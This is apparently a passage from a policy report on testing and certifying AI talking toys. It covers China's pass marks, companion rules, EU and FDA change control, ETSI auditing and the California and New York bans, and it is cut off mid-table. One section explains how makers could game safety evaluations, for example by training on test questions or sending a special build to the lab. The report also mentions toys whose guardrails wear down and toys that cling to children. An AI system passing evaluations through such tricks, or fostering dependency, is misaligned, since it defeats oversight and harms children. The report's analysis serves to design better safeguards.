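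The sample is easily large enough to enforce this pass mark. If each question is an independent draw, a model that fails 8 per cent of the time will pass more than 99 times in 100, while one that fails 12 per cent of the time will pass about 3 times in 100. But the mark the authorities have set is too lenient for a toy. By the 3/n rule, the same 1,000 questions could support a limit of about 0.3 per cent if the scheme allowed no failures.

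The standard sets higher pass marks for training data than for what the system says. At least 96 per cent of the data must be acceptable when people check a random sample of 4,000 or more items, and 98 per cent when software does the checking. These marks are not really comparable with those for the system's answers, because every test question concerns the listed risks and most training data does not.

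People have to mark 1,600 answers by hand, including those from the two refusal tests. At a minute each, this would take one person less than four working days. China says companies have filed 700 generative AI models, according to an Express Tribune headline. If each company did the minimum, people have marked over a million answers by hand for these filings. It is therefore practicable to test what AI systems say on a large scale against a fixed pass mark. A filing is still weaker than a certificate, because the company may have written the questions and marked the answers itself.

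The pass mark also applies to the model's output before any further processing. A toy may do better than its model because a filter can catch some bad answers. It may also do worse, since the test doesn't include speech recognition errors or long conversations. Both documents count questions, but neither sets a minimum conversation length. A test could therefore miss the gradual weakening of filters that Daily Voice reported in two toys.

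For models that run on a device instead of a server, the 2025 standard adds a check on the finished product. The device must compare its replies with a keyword library and keep exportable safety logs. These logs could help an investigator who has no transcript, but they would also create another record of the child's conversations.

### Child safety in a list of 31 risks

Neither document has a category for harm to children. CSET notes that some of the listed risks, such as disclosing personal information, are familiar internationally, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet. The list has five groups:

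| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | What it could catch in a talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Violent or sexual content, which together form one of the eight risks |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Stereotypes and insults |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Very little |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Advice that endangers health; breaches of privacy |
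| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medicine or counselling | 2 | 40 | Seriously wrong or useless answers, if the toy counts as such a service |

Three risks in the first group (subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and separatism) together need at least 150 questions. Endangering someone's physical or mental health, which would cover advice on matches and knives, needs only 20, as does disclosing trade secrets.

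These proportions matter because the 90 per cent pass mark applies to the sample as a whole. In a bank of 2,000 questions with only the minimum number on these subjects, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 on violence and sex and about 10 on endangering health. A model could fail all 35 and still score 96.5 per cent. It could also pass the test of refusals. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse concern violence and sex, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, and the rules allow 15 failures.

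So a model that always answered dangerous and sexual questions badly could pass every test in the standard if it did well on everything else. A conscientious company would presumably notice, and one that wrote more than the minimum number of questions on these subjects would find it harder to pass. But the published pass marks wouldn't require the company to fix the model.

A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, but it would need a larger bank of test questions. If a toy answers 20 questions about health without a failure, that rules out only failure rates above about 14 per cent, so 20 questions are far too few to show that the toy is safe on the subject.

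The method could easily work with a different list. A children's scheme could keep the sample sizes and the two refusal tests, but replace subversion and trade secrets with matches, medicines, secrets and goodbyes. The questions a model should answer could cover topics such as dogs and volcanoes, instead of China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which they must cover now.

The 2025 standard requires services suitable for minors to let guardians limit how long a child uses them, to actively display wholesome content, and not to sell minors things they aren't legally competent to buy. None of these rules sets a pass mark for the replies a child hears.

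### China's rules for AI companions

Newer Chinese rules come much closer to addressing parents' worries about talking toys. At the end of 2025 the government published draft rules on AI that interacts emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as a move well beyond content control towards addressing psychological harm. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

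Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties article by article. A service must not encourage emotional dependency, or generate content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. When a user shows extreme emotions, it must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. When a user wants to leave, it must stop promptly and not try to keep them talking. A robot that protests when a child says goodbye would seem to break this rule.

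Whether the rules cover a particular toy is less certain. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, which fits a toy bear that introduces itself as a best friend. But they exclude learning and education services, so the bear's maker might claim the exclusion by calling it a teacher.

The wording of one ban could determine whether companies may sell such toys for children in China. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the rules forbid offering "virtual companions" or romantic partners to minors. Read literally, this would rule out any toy sold as a companion. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes a narrower ban on virtual intimate relationships. Its examples are family members and partners, and don't include a best friend. It also says that children under 14 can use other human-like services if a parent consents. The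 firm's version is more plausible because a rule on parental consent would have little purpose if the law banned every companion for children.

Companies must assess a companion service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers the company's safety measures, its training data, how it recognises and responds to users in extreme situations, its protections for minors and its handling of complaints. Provincial authorities review the reports in writing once a year. Latham & Watkins mention no question bank, sample size or pass mark. The usual fine for a serious breach, or for refusing to correct one, is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), which may be less than a thorough test would cost.

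Companion services in China must also follow the general rules on generative AI, so a talking toy bear could come under both sets of rules. The companion rules include sensible duties towards children, but the only pass mark is in the general rules, which have no category for children.

Chinese officials are working on rules that might close this gap. In November 2025 the industry ministry said it would draw up safety standards to stop AI toys from endangering children's physical or mental health (Zhu, 2025, *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids*). From 17 June to 16 August 2026, TC260 consulted on guidelines for AI applications involving minors (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on guidelines*). It isn't clear whether either project will set a pass mark for replies.

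Russia already has a standard for AI toys. Life.ru's *«Не замена мамы и папы»* (2026) quotes Alexei Tyulpin, a certification expert, who says that toys must not cause fear, aggression or excessive emotional attachment, or replace conversation with parents. Few other toy standards make such claims about behaviour. Testing these claims would require a limit on how much attachment is acceptable, and it is unclear whether the standard sets that limit.

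### How a company could game the test

The easiest way for a company to raise its score is to fill its question bank with blunt requests that any current model refuses. The bank could still cover all 31 risks, and neither Chinese document sets a level of difficulty. An outside body could prevent this by writing the questions itself and giving every company the same ones. It could also include questions that several well-known models have already failed, so that a model could not score highly just by refusing blunt requests.

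A company can also train its model on the test. The 2025 standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and test the model again. This is a good way to fix known faults, but the standard doesn't require a company to keep its training questions separate from its test questions. If they overlap, the score partly measures how well the model remembers questions it was trained on.

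Suppose training has corrected a model's answers to 80 per cent of the questions in the bank, but the model still fails 40 per cent of questions it hasn't seen. It would pass the test, failing only about 8 per cent of the questions, and its owner might honestly believe it was safe.

Updating the bank every month helps less than it seems to, because the same company writes the new questions and the standard doesn't specify how many must change. It would be better for an outside body to test the model on both published questions and secret ones of the same difficulty. A much higher score on the published questions would suggest that the company had trained the model on them.

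A talking toy sends whatever it hears to a server, so the maker or its supplier may have a recording of every secret question by the end of the test. A certifier would have to use each question once and write new ones for the next round. It could publish the old ones afterwards so that outsiders could judge whether the test had been fair.

Repeating a test until the system passes mainly helps systems close to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 90 per cent and a single sample of 1,000, a model that fails 11 per cent of the time has about a 17 per cent chance of passing. If it can take the test five times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 60 per cent. A model that fails 20 per cent of the time would practically never pass, however many times it was tested.

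A certifier can publish every attempt, including those that companies abandon. Companies would dislike this because, as ESRB said of privacy seals, publicity discourages applicants. A milder rule would require two passes in a row on fresh questions, which would cut the borderline model's chance of passing from 17 per cent to about 3. Private rehearsals would then do little harm, because a lucky rehearsal wouldn't count towards the official result.

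The hardest trick to detect is giving the laboratory a special version, because better test questions would not reveal it. A maker could send the laboratory a toy bear with stricter instructions than the one in the shops. Since the model runs on a server, the maker could even send the same bear it sells and apply the stricter instructions only to the laboratory's account.

The remedy is to buy toys in ordinary shops, register them under ordinary names and test them from ordinary homes at unannounced times. PIRG already buys its toys, and even the $120 panda costs little compared with the staff time for a long test. Amazon now requires brands of AI toys to obtain approval before selling them, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Amazon could order toys for testing from the same sellers as its customers do.

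The certifier could then compare the shop-bought bear with the one the maker supplied. If the supplied bear failed 20 of 1,000 questions and the shop-bought bear failed 60 of 1,000 equally difficult ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The maker might have an innocent explanation, such as an update between the two tests, and its records should show when it made the change.

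## What happens to a certificate when the model changes

An honest maker can still sell a toy bear that behaves differently from the one the laboratory tested, because the bear's words come from a server and several companies can change what runs on it. A certificate for the bear's behaviour must therefore define exactly what it covers and what happens when any of it changes.

### What the certificate covers

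Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI products are largely in place, but the testing tools and metrics are still being developed. An early step in any such procedure is to define what is being certified, and for a talking toy that could be several things. Several kinds of change can alter a toy's replies without anyone touching the toy.

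| What changes | Who decides | What could happen to the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier, or the toy maker if it switches supplier | Almost anything, including what the toy refuses to discuss |
| Standing instructions | Toy maker | A rule about matches disappears, or a new personality clings to the child |
| Filters | Toy maker or supplier | More bad replies get through, or more harmless ones don't |
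| Memory | Toy maker | Long conversations wear down the guardrails; old confidences resurface |
| Speech recognition | Often another supplier | New mishearings reach the model |
| Synthetic voice | Often another supplier | The same goodbye sounds cheerful or wounded |
| Parental settings | Parent | A custom prompt adds instructions that nobody tested |

A certificate for the language model alone would be the cheapest, since one test could serve many toys. But the same model can produce careful replies under one maker's instructions and reckless ones under another's. Certifying the instructions and filters too would cover everything that shapes the wording, but not the microphone and speech recognition, where the reply to the sad three-year-old went wrong. A certificate for the whole toy, at its default settings, comes closest to covering what a parent is buying, but it is also the hardest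 to keep up to date, because a change in any row of the table could make it wrong.

A change to memory is easy to overlook because memory looks like a convenience feature. If a maker certifies a toy bear whose memory is cleared after each reply, and later extends that memory to a whole afternoon, the laboratory's results no longer describe the bear, even though the model, instructions and filters are the same.

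The certifier also needs a way to detect changes. For the instructions and filter settings, the maker can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if a single character does. Changes to a rented model are harder to detect. Suppliers commonly offer a dated version, which is meant to stay the same, and a general name that always points to the newest version. A toy that uses the general name can get a new model overnight without its maker doing anything. Suppliers eventually retire the dated versions as well.

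### PIRG poses as a toy company

In early 2026 PIRG investigated how models not meant for children end up in toys. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results on 2 March, according to a PIRG email that Giese reposted in *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026). The researchers applied for developer access at five AI companies under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives the fuller account of what the companies asked.

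| Company | What it asked at sign-up | Its rules on children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Basic details, such as an email address and credit card | No under-13s on its own chatbot; toy makers may use its models |
| Google | The same | Developers may not use its models in products for minors |
| Meta | The same | No under-13s on its own chatbot |
| xAI | The same | No under-13s on its own chatbot |
| Anthropic | Also how the researchers would use the model, and whether the product was for minors | No under-18s on its own chatbot |

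Once they had access, the researchers used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. They also found at least five toys on sale online that were advertised as running on Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban.

This test covered only the sign-up process, and suppliers can also check what developers do later. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors and takes action against developers who break its rules. Anthropic's questions are better than none, but a company could hide its plans by lying in its answers. Still, four of the five suppliers didn't ask a company with "AI Toy" in its name whether it was making something for children, so a certifier can't assume that the supplier has already considered whether its model suits a six-year-old.

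The investigation also turned up a more basic problem for certifiers, who may not know which model a toy uses. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, but FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. When PIRG asked, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore reports PIRG's suggestion that the claim may be false, and raises two other possibilities, that FoloToy opened a new account under another name or that it runs one of the models OpenAI lets anyone download. Nobody outside the two companies seems to know which is true. Fairplay (2026) objected in a letter to toy companies that makers don't disclose which models or guardrails they use. Until makers disclose the model, at least to the certifier, nobody can tie a certificate to it.

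### What each company could certify

The supplier and the toy maker each control a different part of the toy, so neither can vouch for all of it. A supplier could certify that a dated version of its model passed a published test for children's products under a standard set of instructions, but it can't certify a toy that gives the model instructions the supplier hasn't read. It could also commit to keeping that version available for a stated time and to giving notice before retiring it.

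The toy maker can certify the finished bear, because it can test the bear without seeing inside the model. It can't promise that the model will stay the same unless the supplier has promised that by contract. The supplier can also cut the maker off, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. The maker then has to find another model quickly or leave thousands of bears unable to talk, and it will be tempted to put off testing the replacement.

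EU law divides the paperwork in a similar way. Paul and Nandy explain that a company building on another's model documents only the layers it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data (examples used for further training) and reference documents. This division works well enough for documents, but two good certificates don't guarantee a safe toy, so someone still has to test the toy as a whole.

### When EU law requires a fresh assessment

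Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The rule doesn't apply to toys whose AI isn't high-risk.

Paul and Nandy argue that changes to a model's prompts, reference documents, add-on training and input limit all affect its behaviour, but that none clearly counts as a substantial modification. In their example, a bank's advisory chatbot passes its assessment, and three weeks later the company updates the documents the chatbot consults. The share of invented answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent, but nobody reassesses the system because the model itself hasn't changed.

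They may be conceding too much, since the Act's definition doesn't mention the model's internal weights. A new prompt that makes a bear explain how to strike a match would affect its compliance with the rules on risk and robustness, so it should meet the definition. But the duty to reassess depends on whether the change affected compliance, and the only reliable way for the maker of a generative system to find out is to test it again. A maker that doesn't test can sincerely believe that its new prompt was a minor edit.

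The words "foresee or plan" leave another gap. A toy maker could write in its technical file that it expects to replace the model twice a year, and on a generous reading, every replacement would then count as a planned change. An assessor should accept such a plan only if it also sets out the requirements the new model must meet before children talk to it.

Paul and Nandy propose letting events trigger the checks, which would avoid arguments over definitions. Their system monitors changes in prompts, reference documents, add-on training, the overall pattern of outputs and the model's abilities. The mildest signals start an automated retest within four hours, more serious ones add human review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered ability leads to a full reassessment. Oddly, their list has no separate entry for a supplier replacing the whole model, though a change in outputs might reveal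 it.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for a similar problem with medical devices. A company whose software finds signs of disease in scans may want to retrain it as more scans become available. Applying for approval each time would be slow, but letting the company change the software without limit would make the original approval meaningless. Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device.

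The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Larger changes go through the ordinary procedure.

A plan for a toy bear might let the maker switch to a newer model from the same supplier if the complete bear fails at most three of 3,000 new test conversations, with no failure involving sex or immediate danger. The maker would give the new model to 1 per cent of its bears for a week and keep the old model ready. It could reword a story prompt freely, but would need the certifier's approval to lengthen the bear's memory.

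Such a plan would suit toys better than requiring a new certificate for every edit, which would punish a maker for fixing a dangerous reply the day it was reported. But toys differ from medical software in two ways. Software that reads scans can usually be checked against a correct diagnosis, whereas a conversation has to be judged by a rubric that people have argued over. And a medical company that trains its own model decides when to replace it, while a toy maker may learn about a replacement from its supplier. The plan works only if the old version keeps running until the tests on the new one are finished.

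### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, sets out how a company can check an AI system throughout its use by turning legal and technical requirements into automated measurements. For each requirement, the company defines a metric, sets and justifies a threshold, and decides how often to measure. Stakeholders review this method at the start and again after significant changes. Software then collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

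Each new model the company deploys triggers a check, as do other updates, scheduled reviews, and warning signs such as worsening performance or a security anomaly. If the results miss the thresholds, the assessor must revoke or adjust the conformity status. The specification doesn't set how many failures lead to suspension, because that depends on each company's own thresholds.

Of ETSI's two invented examples, the one closest to a talking toy is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. The company checks for leaks of personal data, as a privacy auditor might, by scanning the assistant's outputs and logs every week and after each deployment. The limit is 0.5 per cent, because the scanner's false alarms make zero impractical, and the assistant passes with 0.3 per cent.

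The other example is a system that forecasts sales. Every day, the company checks how far current data have moved from the data used in training, using a measure called the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is category $i$'s share of the original data, and $q_i$ is its share now. The limit is 0.20. After three days above it, with the latest value at 0.27, the system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and the company has eight days to retrain it.

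An index like this would be a poor way to detect harmful changes in a toy's behaviour. Suppose a toy bear used to refuse 5 per cent of children's requests and, after a model update, refuses only 1 per cent. The index would be about 0.07, and under the rule of thumb in ETSI's example, anything below 0.1 is stable. The bear may have stopped refusing most of the questions it ought to refuse, but the index stays low because those questions were rare. A certifier would do better to keep asking the bear difficult questions and count the bad answers.

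Under the ETSI specification, when a toy maker rents its model, its checks can automatically look up the supplier's conformity status, so that a problem with the model shows up in the status of every toy that uses it. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", where a certification body's software monitors the evidence and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. But the company being audited defines the metrics, runs the measurements and provides the evidence, even when someone outside makes the decision, so an outside certifier should also talk to toys it has bought itself.

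None of this is compulsory. ETSI presents the approach as a way to meet the aims of the AI Act, but the Act doesn't require it. Paul and Nandy note that the specification isn't a harmonised standard and has no triggers designed for language models.

### A bear certified in January

Suppose a certifier tests a toy bear in January and the bear fails in 0.1 per cent of conversations, which is within the scheme's limit. On 10 March the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same general name for it, and the bear now fails in 1 per cent of conversations. A parent looks up the certificate on 1 April.

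| Type of certificate | What the parent finds | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, valid for a year | "Certified" | It is out of date, and nothing shows this |
| Tied to a version | A certificate for a model that the bear no longer uses, if somebody recorded the change | The parent knows the test no longer applies, but not whether the bear got worse |
| With weekly tests | Probably "suspended" | The parent knows that the bear got worse |

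The word "probably" in the last row depends on the rule for suspension. If the certifier held 300 fresh test conversations a week and suspended the certificate after a single failure, even the January bear would have a 26 per cent chance of losing its certificate in any week. Parents would soon ignore the warnings. If suspension took three failures in one week, the January bear would lose its certificate by bad luck only about once in five years. Under the same rule, the new, worse bear would have a 58 per cent chance of being caught in each weekly test, and a 92 per cent chance in at least one of the three tests before 1 April.

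If 100,000 of these bears each have two conversations a day, the new model produces 2,000 bad conversations a day instead of 200, or 28,000 over a two-week delay. If the maker had used a dated version, it could have held 1,000 test conversations before switching, seen about ten failures where it expected one, and kept the old model. Weekly testing is a backstop for changes that the maker didn't notice or report.

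The new model might also have been safer than the old one. The fixed certificate would then still be correct, but only by luck, and the one tied to a version would lapse just as the bear improved. Only repeated testing shows whether a change made a product safer or less safe. Kumma's behaviour improved after its maker's audit, and a certifier that had failed the bear before the audit would have needed to test it again to recognise the improvement.

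A seal printed on the box would look the same in all these cases. The parent would need a code on the toy that links to the certificate's current status, or a message through the toy's app. Few people look up a certificate again three months after buying a toy.

### The price of watching

Testing with simulated children costs money but doesn't intrude on any child's privacy. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 300 transcripts would need ten hours to judge a week's test. Over a year, that is about a quarter of one person's working time for one toy in one language. Software could read the transcripts first, so that people judged only the conversations it flagged and a random sample of the rest. A company that sells 100,000 bears can afford this, but perhaps not one that sells 2,000. Small makers could share a tested model with fixed instructions and filters, although this would make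 their toys more alike.

Simulated tests miss whatever the testers didn't think of, so a certifier would also want some real conversations. ETSI's list of evidence from systems in use includes user inputs and system outputs, and for a toy the inputs are a child's words. In the support assistant example, the company keeps its measurement evidence for 180 days, twice as long as Curio says it keeps transcripts. In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box*, more than 8 in 10 parents were concerned about AI toys collecting their children's personal information. A certifier that asked for every conversation in order to check what a toy says would make this main privacy concern worse.

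Reviewers don't need to read every conversation. The 100,000 bears have about six million conversations a month. If software picked 1,000 conversations at random before they began and deleted the rest as usual, each bear would have about a 1 per cent chance of having a conversation read that month. If reviewers found no failures in the sample, they could rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent. The maker would need the parents' consent, and families who agree may differ from those who don't.

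Such a sample would contain few of the conversations that matter most. If children are in distress in 0.5 per cent of conversations, the reviewers would see about five a month, too few to judge how the bear handles sadness. They would have to judge that from simulated tests and use the real sample to learn what children talk about. To catch mishearings they would also need the audio, and a recording of an upset child at home is among the most private things a toy can collect. A cautious scheme could ask for audio only from families who volunteer for a short study each time the speech recognition changes.

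## Bans, retailer approval and the legal effect of a certificate

Between September and November 2026, California and New York passed temporary bans on many AI toys, before there was a scheme to certify the toys' conversation. In the same period, large retailers began deciding for themselves which AI toys to sell.

### Two temporary bans

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 867 on 10 September 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 24 November, too late to affect that year's Christmas shopping (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026). The details of California's law below come from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), and those of New York's law come from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

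| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Five years from 22 February 2027 |
| Toys for | Children under 16 | Children aged 12 and younger |
| Banned acts | Making, selling or exchanging the toy, holding it for sale, or offering it to a retailer | Making, selling, exchanging or distributing the toy, or holding it for sale |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The state's attorney general |
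| What they can win | An injunction, damages and legal fees | An injunction and up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proof that anyone was hurt |

Neither law requires families to give up toys they already own, and neither covers every toy that talks. California bans toys containing a "companion chatbot", an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots for customer service and similar business tasks, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

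Makers can dispute whether their products meet the requirement of a lasting relationship. Miko could argue that the Miko 3 sustains no relationship because it had no memory in its ordinary mode. The company now calls it "an educational robot", but has also marketed it as a companion that helps children express their feelings, and a court might find that marketing more persuasive. New York takes its definition from the state's existing law on AI companions. As enacted in 2025, that definition covered systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

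Both laws therefore ban toys that act as companions, although much of the alarm was about dangerous answers. A toy bear that explains how to strike a match might stay on sale in both states if it forgets every conversation. A bear that remembers the child's name and worries would be banned even if it never gave a dangerous answer.

Lawmakers closed one gap in SB 867. An early version covered only toys that the manufacturer "designed or intended" for children. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that they extended it to toys marketed for children and lowered the age limit from 18 to 16. New York's law may also have a gap. It bans anyone from selling a chatbot toy, but its enforcement clause mentions only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop that sells a banned toy would be breaking the law, but it could argue that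 the clause gives the attorney general no power to sue it.

### A pause with no homework

Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced SB 867, said the pause would allow time "to get these protections right". But the law doesn't require anyone to develop a standard, conduct a study or write a report, and it sets no condition that a toy could meet to be sold before 2031.

As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have required four state officials to report within four years on the risks and benefits of chatbot toys. They would have had to examine how the toys respond when a child seems to be in danger, whether children become dependent on them, and whether parents use the parental controls. That list would have been a fair first draft of a test of how the toys converse, but the Assembly's final text omits it.

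According to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), the Toy Association opposes moratoriums but supports studying children's safety. New York has a moratorium but no study, so the association might have welcomed the missing clause. Standards committees and trade groups can still work on AI toys in the meantime, but neither law sets them a deadline, and companies that can't sell the toys in two of the largest states may have less reason to pay for the work.

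Other legislatures have considered shorter or milder measures. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that Pennsylvania lawmakers proposed a three-year moratorium and that a Maryland bill to regulate the toys rather than ban them failed.

### What Amazon and Walmart require

On 23 November 2026 more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling AI toys and offer refunds to past buyers. They invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a risky product should not be allowed just because no one has proved it harmful. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) quotes their letter: "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children".

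In early December Amazon began removing AI toys from brands it hadn't approved. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, lists what a brand must now do:

- offer an experience suitable for children;
- follow privacy laws;
- get parental consent where the law requires it;
- let parents control their child's activity and data.

Most of these conditions concern data and parental control. Only the first could cover what a toy says, and its public wording is no more precise than kidSAFE's "age-appropriate content", though Amazon may give applicants fuller instructions. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, which helped to lead the campaign, told Giella that it was unclear how the company would approve toys in future, and that experts in child development should take part.

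According to Fairplay, the toys Amazon removed included those made by Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, the last two being the makers of the panda and the bunny. Amazon removed both the best and the worst toys in PIRG's tests, and it removed Miko's robot despite Miko's kidSAFE seal. It kept selling AI companions for adults, which parents can still buy for their children.

Approving brands should work better than taking down one listing at a time. Earlier in the autumn, Amazon pulled a plush bunny after the British group Alliance 4 Children reported an answer the toy gave about sexual touching, but a different retailer was selling it there 48 hours later. Brand approval would prevent this kind of relisting, provided Amazon recognises the same bunny under a new name.

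Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected toys for children that don't meet its "certification requirements". It didn't name the certificate or say whether certification involves talking to the toy. If the requirement covers only security and data, a toy could meet it without anyone testing what the toy says. Later, on 4 December, Fairplay's Verghese (2026) announced in *Breaking News* that eBay was also removing AI toys for children.

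A retailer can act within days and across a whole country, but it earns money on every toy it sells and can relax its rules as quickly as it tightened them. Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) want states to ban the toys because they don't trust companies to decide what is safe for children.

### The argument for a pause

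Set out in steps, the campaigners' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Young children trust toys that talk, and grow attached to them.
2. A toy with that much influence can harm a child, either by giving dangerous advice or by taking the place of people.
3. Toys on sale have given dangerous advice, and parents often don't hear it.
4. There is no accepted test that would show which toys are safe.
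5. When a product for small children may be dangerous and nobody can tell, the maker should have to prove that it is safe.

Therefore the toys should stay off the market until makers can prove it.

The claim about trust has some support. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) cites research in which 75 per cent of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth, and notes that one toy, Gabbo, introduces itself as a "friendly, trustworthy buddy". But Alexa usually answers factual questions, so the figure doesn't show how many children would follow a toy bear's advice about matches.

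The evidence of harm is thinner. Testers have heard the toys give dangerous advice, but US regulators had found no physical injuries by February 2026. No published study has followed children for the months or years needed to show whether the toys displace friends and parents. Campaigners can reply that this is why they want a pause. A slow harm, such as a child learning to prefer a companion that never disagrees, would not appear in injury statistics until many children had grown up with the toys.

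PIRG's testers could distinguish the bunny's behaviour from the Miko 3's even without an accepted standard. A rough test could already keep the worst toys out of shops, even if it couldn't show that the rest were acceptable.

Putting the burden of proof on the maker is a familiar value judgement. Federal law already requires a laboratory to test a toy bear's eyes before the bear goes on sale, but the maker of an ordinary bear knows what it has to prove and how. Under SB 867, a company could have records of a million conversations without a problem and a ten-year study showing that children were happy, and still not be allowed to sell its toy. California and New York passed bans that end on a set date, although the campaigners' premises support a ban that ends when a toy passes a test.

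### Hinduja's case against the ban

Hinduja, who studies young people's use of technology, argued against SB 867 in August 2026, shortly before lawmakers settled its final wording. He shares the concern about what the toys say but thinks enforceable standards would address it better.

He objects first that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike. He imagines one toy that gives parents a transcript, deletes it after 90 days and has working parental controls, and another that does none of this. SB 867 bans both, so a maker gains nothing by being careful. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that children would lose technology that might benefit them, and that companies would invest less in it.

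This is the strongest objection to the laws as written. Supporters can answer that a maker may still sell a bear that speaks only approved lines and doesn't act as a friend. The laws therefore reward companies for building simpler toys, but not for making open-ended companions safer, which is the investment Hinduja has in mind.

Hinduja also argues that public testing had already worked without a ban, citing the quick repair of the Kumma bear. But PIRG's November tests, published three months after his article, showed that similar publicity had not fixed Alilo's bunny. Hinduja could reply that there was no rule about what a toy may say for Alilo to break, and that he was asking for such rules. Together, the two cases suggest that publicity works when a company chooses to respond to it.

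His third argument is that researchers need the toys to be in homes, because an afternoon in a laboratory can't show what a year with a talking toy does to a child. He expects a ban to leave everyone in 2031 knowing as little as they do now. But the toys have been on sale for some time, and he cites only one study that observed children with them, the Cambridge study, which had 14 participants. Sales alone evidently don't produce research, because someone also has to recruit families, follow them and pay for the work.

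A ban on sale needn't stop such a study, either. Californian researchers could study toys that families already own, or exchange findings with colleagues in the 48 states without a ban. New York's law is a greater obstacle because it also bans distributing the toys, and lending 200 bears to volunteer families might count as distribution. A short exemption for supervised research would have avoided this problem.

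Finally, Hinduja warns that children will use chatbots on phones and tablets instead. In a survey he published with Justin Patchin, three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. Supporters of the ban can answer that a three-year-old whose talking bear is taken away doesn't download an app, and that teenagers' habits are weak evidence about toddlers. The warning is more convincing for twelve-year-olds.

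New York has also started to regulate chatbot behaviour directly. In October 2026 it banned certain unsafe behaviour with minors, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and Constantin notes that the ban includes sexual conversations. Unlike a ban on the whole product, a rule of this kind distinguishes between careful and careless companies, but it also requires somebody to decide how often a chatbot may break it by accident.

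### Four legal effects of a certificate

If someone did build a sound test for conversation, lawmakers would have to decide what legal effect a certificate should have. The same test could be useful with one effect and harmful with another.

At its weakest, a certificate is only information that parents may use or ignore, and uncertified toys stay on sale. Most quality marks work like this. A certificate can also be a condition of sale. Toys sold in the United States, for example, need third-party test results for small parts. Amazon's approval has a similar effect on its own website, but under Amazon's terms for sellers rather than the law.

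With a presumption of conformity, like the one that comes with the EU's harmonised standards, the maker can still lose, but somebody else has to make the case against it. The most powerful effect is protection from liability, which lets a company defeat a claim because it was certified. COPPA's safe harbor offers members something close to this against the FTC, though only for how they handle data.

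### One burned hand

Suppose a six-year-old asks a certified toy bear how birthday candles work. The bear explains how to strike a match, the child tries it, and treating the burn costs $40,000. The bear had passed a published test three months earlier. Suppose a court would hold the maker responsible if the bear had no certificate. This example ignores the family's health insurance.

| Effect of the certificate | What it changes | Who bears the $40,000 |
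|---|---|---|
| Information only | The maker can show it to the court as evidence of care | The maker |
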